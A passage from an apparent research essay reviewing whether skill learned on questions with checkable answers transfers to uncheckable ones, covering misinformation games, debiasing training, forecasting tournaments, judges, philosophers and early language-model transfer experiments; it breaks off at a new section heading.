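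Longer training may not solve this. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* tested a game spread over five days. Players got better at recognizing misinformation, but the improvement had disappeared by the follow-up.

### Better judgment or more distrust

A player who learned to distrust everything would have scored well on most tests of the game Bad News. Basol and colleagues, for example, showed people 18 false posts and only three true ones, and did not report the results for the true ones. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed five earlier papers to test whether players had become better at telling true news from fake or only more suspicious. The papers covered Bad News and Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19.

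They measured discrimination by AUC, which here is the chance that someone rates a random true post as more reliable than a random false one. Their measure of response bias runs from −1 to 1 and rises as people become more inclined to rate any post as false. The table shows some of the results.

| Trial | People | AUC before and after | Bias before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
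| Bad News, 2020 | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Control group, 2020 | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Bad News, 2021 | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| Go Viral!, 2021 | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Control group, 2021 | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

The games made people more suspicious of all posts but did little or nothing to help them tell true posts from false ones. The 2019 trial found a small improvement, but its true posts were about major news events that many players already knew had happened, so a player could become more suspicious in general and still believe them. In the Go Viral! trial, the control group improved almost as much as the players.

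More suspicion can do harm because most of the news people see is true. After a course, the judge discussed earlier flagged 15 percentage points more of the misleading arguments but also 20 points more of the sound ones. If 100 out of 1,000 news stories are false, a reader who changes in the same way will catch 15 more false stories but reject 180 more true ones.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports combined results for 353 people from new data collected by four teams of students at the University of Victoria in Canada. The teams used more true posts than the earlier trials had. Playing Bad News lowered belief in false posts by 0.58 standard deviations and in true posts by 0.51, and AUC did not change.

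In a trial of 1,002 people in India, discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations after the game. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the later set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination or bias. However, the people who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve either, so easier headlines may not explain the earlier result. Each test had only two true headlines and six false ones, so the results depend heavily on which headlines were chosen.

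#### The reply

Van der Linden and others have since answered the criticism with a larger analysis that uses the same theory, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026). It combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. An earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, also found that inoculation lowered belief in false information by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in true information by 0.20. That meta-analysis included many interventions other than games.

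The psychologist Tom Stafford, who reviewed the dispute in *Helping people spot misinformation*, says the new analysis makes him more inclined to think inoculation works. His main reservation is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false stories that are unrealistically easy to recognize, combining them doesn't remove it.

The independent trials are small, so they can't rule out a slight benefit, but they give reason to doubt that the combined result would hold for other people's headlines. Any real benefit could also be limited to certain kinds of statements. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, people who had learned to attend to accuracy got slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at judging false statements against climate action. They did not improve on false statements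 in favor of it, or on true statements of either kind.

#### Practice with feedback

Inoculation teaches people which signs to look for, whereas RLVR trains a model on many problems with feedback on whether each answer was right. *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) tried the second method on people. Some of the 282 participants practised judging whether news was true or false and got feedback, while others played the game Bad News or had no training. On the final test, all the groups were about equally good at telling true news from false.

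Seabrooke and colleagues list several other trials of feedback. In one with 2,558 people, those who did feedback exercises after playing the game Bad News improved their discrimination by only 0.06 standard deviations, and those who only played the game did not improve. But similar practice markedly improved people's ability to tell real faces from AI-generated ones. Generated faces may share flaws that people can learn to see, whereas false headlines may have little in common besides being false. If so, practice with an answer key helps most when the same signs of error appear in both the practice and the test.

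### Debiasing games and a disguised test

People can also mislead themselves through systematic errors of judgment, which psychologists call biases (a different sense of the word from the response bias discussed above). One example is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what you already believe. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge et al., 2015) tested whether a single session with a computer game or a training video could reduce such errors.

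City, University of London's *Video games improve decision making* summarizes the results. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot (thinking you are less biased than other people) and the fundamental attribution error (attributing people's behavior to their character when their circumstances caused it). The game reduced these biases by about 46% immediately and 35% in the long term, compared with 19% and 20% for the video. In the second experiment, which covered three other biases, the game's advantage was smaller, with reductions of 32% immediately and 24% in the long term, compared with 25% and 19% for the video.

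These tests are close to verifiable problems. Graders can call an answer biased if it breaks an accepted rule. For example, they can tell that an irrelevant number changed someone's estimate of a quantity without knowing the true quantity. But people who have just had a lesson on bias know what the experimenter is looking for, and critics have long objected that debiasing might not help when nothing reminds people to be careful.

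Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing training transfers to improve decision making in the field*, responded with a disguised test, much like the telephone survey about baseball. They gave the training to 290 graduate students from three professional programs. The students also solved a business case for one of their courses, and no one told them it was connected to the training. Because their training dates differed, some solved the case after the training and others before it.

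In the case, the head of a motor-racing team must decide whether to race or withdraw. The story and the possible winnings encourage students to race, but according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, anyone who examines the data objectively should see that the engine is almost certain to fail. The case is modelled on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart, killing its crew.

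Trained students were less likely to choose to race. The journal abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives the reduction as 19%, but the Association for Psychological Science gives it as 29%. The effect was equally strong whether students solved the case about 11 days or at least 43 days after training. Trained students also wrote fewer arguments in favor of racing.

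This is better evidence of transfer than a questionnaire about bias, because students had to notice by themselves that the lesson applied. But it is one study of one case, and the order in which students trained depended on the schedule rather than random assignment. The right answer was also the cautious one, so training that only made students more reluctant to take risks would have produced the same result. Trained students did report less confidence in their choices. A second case in which the data favored racing could have separated better reasoning from greater caution.

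The racing case resembles a one-off strategic decision, but its writers included data that nearly settle the question, so answers can be marked right or wrong. Real strategists often have no such data. According to PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the training was originally for the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, whose analysts often face questions without such data. The racing case can't show whether the training helps with those questions. In *Better forecasting*, Jason Collins, who writes about behavioral economics, says there is limited evidence that debiasing training improves decisions, with forecasting training a rare exception.

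### Calibration and forecasting

People often overestimate how much they know. Someone is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. People can practise calibration on almost any checkable question by stating a probability and then finding out the answer. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* reports that the foundation reviewed the research on calibration training and found enough support to commission a training game for its staff.

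The most important test of forecasting training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and colleagues that entered four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for the outcomes of political and economic events, such as the 2012 Russian presidential election. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared trained volunteers with a control group.

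The training took less than an hour a year. According to Collins, forecasters learned either probabilistic reasoning or how to develop scenarios. Those who studied scenarios learned to make their probabilities add up to 100%, examine their assumptions, identify the causes of events and consider the best and worst cases. The main course, CHAMPS KNOW, combined advice on avoiding biases with advice on politics. For example, it taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened.

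Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than the control group's. The gain was modest but impressive for such a short course, and it was consistent over the four years. The questions also covered many subjects that the course did not.

Part of the gain might come from better calibration alone. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many events a 90% chance, and 70% of them happen. The average Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster learns to say 70% instead, the score falls to 0.21, a 16% improvement, without the forecaster getting any better at telling which events will happen. Unlike blanket distrust, this makes forecasts more accurate. It could also help on questions that nobody can check, but only if people are overconfident about those too. Someone who learned to be less confident on easy questions might become too cautious on others.

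The course taught many things at once, and Chang and colleagues say that future work should find out which parts helped most on which kinds of question. This matters for transfer because advice about past frequencies works best for events that have happened many times, such as elections, and is harder to apply to unprecedented ones. Advice about examining assumptions might apply almost anywhere, but the overall score doesn't show whether that advice helped.

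### How close the tests came to uncheckable questions

The forecasting tournaments came closest to testing people on questions without an answer key. When the volunteers made their forecasts, not even the organizers knew the answers, so nobody could do well by guessing what an experimenter wanted. But the organizers chose questions that events would soon settle, and defined in advance what would count as each answer. The tournaments therefore don't show whether skilled forecasters are also accurate over decades, and no training course has yet had time to show a benefit over that span.

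No experiment tested whether training helps people reach better conclusions in ethics. A partial test could use the game in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, which teaches people to spot the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of assuming that something is good because it is natural. People make the same mistake in ethics, for example when they argue that eating meat is right because other animals do it. An experimenter could train people on claims about vaccines, then ask them to judge arguments about meat, including sound arguments that mention nature without making the mistake. Logicians could provide the correct answers for the arguments, even though nobody has a verified answer to whether eating meat is wrong.

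## Studies of experts on questions that give no feedback

Professionals practise for decades, whereas training courses last minutes or months. If long practice on questions with answers builds a general ability to reason, experts should also judge well on questions that give no feedback. Researchers have studied how well forecasters, judges and philosophers handle such questions. Because people choose their own careers, these studies can't isolate the effect of practice, but they do show how far experts' skill extends to questions without feedback.

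### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman set out to map their disagreement about intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they agreed on most points. Klein had studied firefighting commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, and Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. They describe skilled intuition as recognition. A chess master, for example, knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and a familiar one brings a good move to mind. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how, but researchers who asked them about particular cases found a set of warning signs, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults.

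People can learn such patterns only if the situation offers cues that reliably go with the outcome, and if they get long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings and sick infants offer reliable cues. Share prices don't, because traders would already have acted on any public information that reliably predicted a rise.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that researchers were paying too little attention to the tasks experts perform. He found skill among astronomers, test pilots, mathematicians and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Experts tended to do well when they judged things rather than people's behavior, met similar problems repeatedly and got feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise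 exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions. Questions of strategy and ethics meet few of these conditions.

Experts can also be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Experts often can't tell where their skill ends, because an intuition that comes from experience feels the same as one that comes from a misleading shortcut. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure when he assessed the next candidate.

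Experts' intuitions may not follow even a rule they know well. In a 1971 study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, statisticians and methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, said how large a sample they would use in various experiments. They answered intuitively and chose badly. Like the people who remembered the fortress story but didn't think to use it on the tumor, they didn't apply rules they knew, even though they had taught those rules professionally. Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to calculate sample sizes instead, but philosophers who distrust an intuition about a moral case have no calculation to use.

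People can sometimes improve without learning whether they were right, by becoming more consistent. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the same weights to the test results every time. This suggests that a model could become somewhat more accurate on uncheckable questions by learning to judge similar cases the same way. But the formula helped only because the clinicians' usual weights were roughly right.

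### Feedback on the wrong cases

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if feedback is plentiful and accurate, and wicked if it is missing or misleading. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York physician who diagnosed typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. The physician's predictions kept coming true because he was carrying the disease between patients on his hands.

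In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) refined the idea by comparing the setting where people learn something with the setting where they use it. Suppose a personnel manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test, then sees how well they do the job. The feedback is accurate but leaves out the applicants the company turned away. It prepares the manager well to predict how high scorers will do, but may be misleading about low scorers.

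On this definition, problems with an answer key can be a kind environment for learning mathematics but a wicked one for learning to judge ethical arguments. The missing cases are the questions that nobody can settle. Hogarth and colleagues point out that more data may not help when the two settings differ systematically. It is unclear how people should correct for missing cases, even when they know about them, and most people assume that the settings match. Sometimes this assumption is correct. If the test predicts performance equally well at every score, the manager's guesses about low scorers will be right, but the manager can't confirm this from the company's records.

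### Political forecasts over decades

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of experts in an environment with poor feedback. Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Kahneman and Klein concluded from the results that experts were no better at long-range political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers, and that the task is impossible.

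Tetlock and colleagues have since said that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Specialists did better than chance, but they struggled to beat people from other fields, or simple extrapolation on matters such as changes of leader and economic indicators. The main study covered forecasts of up to five years, so it couldn't show that longer ones are futile. In that study, style of thinking mattered more than credentials. "Foxes", who combined many small ideas and doubted themselves, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who applied one big theory to everything.

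A small side project covered longer periods. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether countries' borders would change. The last forecasts came due in 2022. The table averages the results over all three periods (lower Brier scores are better).

| Subject | Forecasters | Brier score | Forecasts above 50% that were wrong | Forecasts below 50% that were wrong |
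|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 23% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 45% | 4% |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.097 | 24% | 9% |
| Borders | Others | 0.092 | 27% | 10% |

In *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock calls the nuclear specialists' success the surprise finding. They overestimated the risk by less than everyone else and raised fewer false alarms, so they weren't just more alarmed. Nobody had ever given them feedback on a 25-year forecast, so knowledge from elsewhere must have carried over to a much longer period. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with time, possibly because building a bomb takes years of work that specialists can follow, while a border can move after a sudden war or the collapse of a government.

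The nuclear result contradicts the claim that long-range political forecasting is impossible, but the evidence is thin. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists, and all the changes they had to predict were in India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance. The specialists may have done better because they knew more about reactors and governments, not because they reasoned better. If so, their knowledge of the subject stayed useful over a longer period, which requires much less transfer than applying reasoning skills from mathematics to foreign policy.

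#### What can be checked without waiting

A long-range forecast can be checked immediately for consistency with the same person's five-year forecast. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance for the next five years and thinks the risk stays constant, the chance should be 36% for ten years and 67% for 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that people's longer-range forecasts differed by an average of about 8 percentage points from the figures implied by their own five-year forecasts. Specialists were not clearly more consistent than other forecasters overall, though nuclear specialists came closest to the implied figures when the five-year forecast was 10% or more. A model could learn to do this calculation perfectly and still start from the wrong five-year figure.

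In 1997 the forecasters also judged the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in combat in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better record. But they agree with everyone else about the next 75, so knowing who was more accurate barely helps us estimate the risk by 2097. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score for that period would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. When an event is rare, someone with a good record may understand the risk or may just always expect nothing to happen.

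### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock co-founded, began a much larger test called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, as well as superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about events less than two years away. They forecast short-range events and the risk of disaster by 2100, and earned money for being accurate and for persuading one another.

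According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Four months of discussion barely moved either group. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. Some participants blamed the format, in which they discussed complicated subjects in slow, anonymous comment threads. One said that feedback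 often took over a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Live conversations might have changed more minds.

The institute also surveyed the public about extinction, and people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, most of whom had thought about probabilities or these risks before, but the institute had not tested this. Nobody can use outcomes to check which format gives more accurate estimates of extinction risk.

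The gap between the two groups reflects more than subject knowledge and forecasting skill. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), and one reader of the announcement suggested that those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

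#### How the forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. On these, superforecasters and experts in the relevant subject were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Because the superforecasters matched specialists in fields outside their own, this is good evidence that some forecasting skill transfers between subjects. However, individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

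Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

By contrast, the experts made the larger errors on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may expect more from new technology than superforecasters do, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen. If so, their greater accuracy on AI is weaker evidence that they understand AI than it seems.

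The forecasters' errors on AI continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. One possible reason for the superforecasters' errors is that they learned their skill on political questions, where predicting little change is usually right. The same habit would lead to errors in a fast-changing field, which would make this a case of negative transfer.

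#### Choosing advisers by track record

The institute tested whether people who were right about 2025 hold different views on long-range risk, and found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks. A government that wants advice about 2100 therefore can't yet use track records to decide which side of the argument about AI risk to believe.

This leaves open whether accurate forecasters are better at judging 2100, because nobody knows the answer yet. The test could also have missed a weak relationship. Even with all 169 people, chance could easily move a correlation by 0.15 in either direction, and 38 questions are a noisy measure of anyone's skill. Even if accurate forecasters do judge 2100 better, their median can match that of less accurate people, provided the less accurate guess too high and too low equally often. In that case the better forecasters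 would agree with one another more closely, which a correlation with the level of risk doesn't measure. Close agreement could also come from a shared mistake.

A more basic problem is that people with very different long-run views may make similar short-run predictions. Participants who were most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range indicators. Scoring those indicators therefore can't do much to distinguish the two groups, just as more theorems couldn't distinguish the two constitutions in Shulman's plan.

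Track records are still useful for ruling people out, since the gap between participants and the public was large. They are more useful when the past questions resemble the ones the adviser will face, and a good record on elections was a poor guide to forecasts of AI. Another option is to take the median of many forecasts, which improved accuracy by about one standard deviation on the questions with answers. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging helped most over 25 years. But averaging only removes errors that differ between people, so it couldn't have corrected a whole group's low expectations of AI.

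### Judges, numbers and political bias

Judges have to decide what a law means, and no experiment can show that they got it right. Higher courts can overturn their decisions and other lawyers can criticize them, but this feedback mostly reflects whether their profession agrees with them. Legal interpretation is therefore a useful test of whether people can learn to resist bias on questions that have no independent answer.

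In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and colleagues gave legal problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One problem was whether people who left reusable water containers in a desert had broken a law against littering. The experimenters varied who had left the containers. In one version it was a group that helps undocumented immigrants, which might make liberals more lenient and conservatives less so. The law and the act stayed the same, so a participant's politics shouldn't affect the answer.

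The public's answers depended on their cultural and political values, but the judges' and lawyers' answers did not. Law students were only a little less biased than the public. This suggests that legal experience teaches people to set their politics aside, although people who can do so might also be more likely to stay in the profession. But the judges' views on climate change and marijuana legalization divided along the same lines as the public's. Kahan and colleagues concluded that legal training protects judgment from political bias only when the decision calls for legal reasoning.

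The result offers mixed support for training models on checkable questions. The judges learned to set politics aside without an answer key, so ground truth isn't always necessary. But the skill didn't transfer outside the law, even though weighing evidence about climate change also requires people to set politics aside. The comparison isn't perfect, because people can disagree about marijuana without any error in reasoning. The experiment also measured whether politics affected the judges' interpretations, not whether the interpretations were correct, so judges who all shared another bias could still pass.

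Kahan's earlier work suggested something worse, that reasoning skill can make political bias stronger. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

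The experimenters did not show people the last column. Patients who didn't use the cream were more likely to improve, but the cream seems to work if people look only at the largest number. People who were good with numbers found the right answer more often. Other participants saw the same kind of table about whether crime had fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. With this table, skill with numbers helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most. Kahan and colleagues hypothesized that numerate people check a table carefully when the obvious answer is unwelcome, and otherwise accept that answer.

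Later studies have cast doubt on the claim about numeracy. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson et al., 2021) did not clearly reproduce the pattern, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. These results remove most of the reason to fear that better reasoning makes people more partisan, but they don't show that it makes people less partisan. If numerate people are as biased as everyone else, then being able to interpret data on skin creams doesn't by itself lead people to check conclusions they like.

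### Do philosophers judge moral cases better?

Philosophers spend their careers on questions with no agreed answers, so nobody can simply check whether their conclusions are right. Experimenters can still test whether philosophers' judgments depend on things that should not matter. Suppose 60% of philosophers approve of an action when they read about it before another case, and 40% approve when they read about it afterwards. If the experimenter chose the order at random, it determined the verdicts of at least about a fifth of them. This shows that their judgments are unreliable, though not which verdict is right.

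In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman compared 324 professional philosophers with 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people from outside academia. Participants judged a series of moral cases in different orders. In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one case, the person can turn the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, they can push someone in front of it. Other cases tested whether participants thought it was worse to cause harm than to allow it, and whether they thought bad luck made an act worse.

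The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. It also changed which general principles they accepted afterwards, such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The philosophers may have treated their verdicts as evidence, though these came partly from the order, and then chosen principles to fit them. If so, their training helped them justify their judgments better without making those judgments more reliable.

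In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers would do better if they took their time. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They tested order effects with trolley cases and framing effects with a version of a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. In the original problem, one program saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone. Most people choose the certain option when the problem describes how many people will live, and the gamble when it describes how many will die, though the outcomes are identical.

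Philosophers were as susceptible to both effects as other academics. The delay did not help, and neither did familiarity with the problems, a settled opinion before the experiment, or expertise on the specific issue. The result for experts is especially awkward, because someone who specializes in trolley cases should have a considered view that doesn't depend on which case comes first.

#### Evidence of some expertise

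Philosophers have done better in other experiments. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), tested ethicists and lay people for five well-known biases. The ethicists still showed some of the biases, but had a slight advantage over lay people in some cases. Guido Löhr, in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense* (2019), found that philosophers were more consistent than lay people in judging versions of Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives its users any experience they want. Philosophical training, or a talent for philosophy, may therefore protect people from some errors but not others.

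Research on intuition makes this uneven pattern less surprising. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues argued in *Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?* (2010) that philosophers don't get the kind of feedback that builds reliable intuitions in other fields. A philosopher who judges a trolley case wrongly never sees an outcome that reveals the mistake. Colleagues may object, but many of them have the same intuitions and learned from the same books.

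Some philosophers reply that these experiments test the wrong skill. Max Deutsch argues in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015) that philosophers defend their verdicts about cases with arguments and don't rely on the verdicts being intuitive. On this view, a philosopher's expertise lies in drawing distinctions, finding hidden premises and anticipating objections over months of work. The experiments asked for ratings in an online survey, and a short delay is a poor substitute for writing a paper and answering its critics. Similarly, the statisticians with bad intuitions about sample size were still good statisticians because they could calculate the right answer.

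The reply still has to show that careful argument can correct a philosopher's intuitions as calculation corrects a statistician's. The calculation works because it doesn't depend on the intuition. But philosophical arguments often start from verdicts about cases, and the order in which philosophers see cases can affect which general principles they endorse. This suggests that errors in the verdicts can spread to the rest of the argument. Careful philosophers could catch some of these errors by finding a contradiction. An experiment could test this by having philosophers write full arguments after seeing cases in different orders, then checking whether the order still affects their conclusions.

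### Does expertise stop or become invisible?

One explanation for all these results is that expertise depends on feedback and weakens on questions other than the ones that provided it. Another is that people keep a general skill on uncheckable questions, but nobody can detect it without knowing the right answers. We can't use Dai's remark that brilliant cryptographers can be poor philosophers to decide between these explanations, because it relies on his own judgment of who is good at philosophy.

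The strongest evidence for a general skill comes from forecasting. Superforecasters matched experts in fields that were not their own, and Tetlock's foxes did better across many political subjects because of how they thought. But events later settled all of these questions. Superforecasters may also have been good reasoners before they started, in which case their success is little evidence of what practice would do for someone else.

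If the skill also carried over to uncheckable questions, it should have some effect on tests that need no answer key. People who reason well should be less swayed by the order in which they see two cases and less likely to let politics decide what they believe. Philosophers mostly failed the first test, and judges passed the second only on legal problems. A large undetected improvement in quick judgments is therefore unlikely. An improvement in long arguments is harder to rule out, because these studies hardly tested them.

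The studies also suggest that people can learn from feedback that doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. Judges learned to keep politics out of legal interpretation in a profession that criticizes decisions that seem political, whereas philosophers rarely find out that the order of the cases affected their answers. Developers could give a model similar feedback on ethical questions by showing it the same cases in different orders and wordings and penalizing it when its answers change. This would train the model directly on ethical questions instead of relying on transfer, though it could also avoid the penalty by giving the same wrong answer every time.

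Better evidence on long-range strategy will come from the 2022 tournament, which has more questions that resolve in 2030 and 2050. Those results will show whether the participants who were most accurate by 2025 remain the most accurate over longer periods.

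## Experiments that train language models in one domain and test them in another

Unlike people, language models can be copied, so researchers can train copies of one model on different material and compare the results. Most of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are cheap enough to train many times. The best commercial models are far more capable and may behave differently. Many of the experiments used Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In a name such as Qwen3-4B-Base, "4B" means that the model has 4 billion parameters, and "Base" means that it has had only pretraining.

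### From mathematics to other subjects with answers

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began by testing more than 20 open models that other groups had trained to reason. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not improved similarly on other tasks. The training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or design. Models trained by reinforcement learning mostly kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning often lost some of theirs. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce written answers, such as a stronger model's worked solutions.

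Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger Qwen model. Another generated its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before training | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
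|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every score, though some only slightly. Imitation helped with science and planning but made the model much worse at following instructions. Both methods raised the planning score from 10.7 to more than 65. A jump that large from practice on mathematics suggests that the base model had often failed to give a usable answer, so part of the gain may come from learning how to take a test.

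Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal states and choice of words less than imitation did. The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes reinforcement learning's better transfer to on-policy training, which is training on text the model itself wrote. Supervised learning also transferred well when it used such text. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* adds that short experiments can understate how well imitation transfers, because performance in other subjects falls at first, then recovers and improves as training continues.

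This matters for Carlsmith's suggestion of training models partly on examples of excellent philosophy. If on-policy training transfers better, it might be safer to have the model write its own philosophy and have someone grade it. But that requires a reliable grader, which philosophy lacks.

#### A less encouraging result

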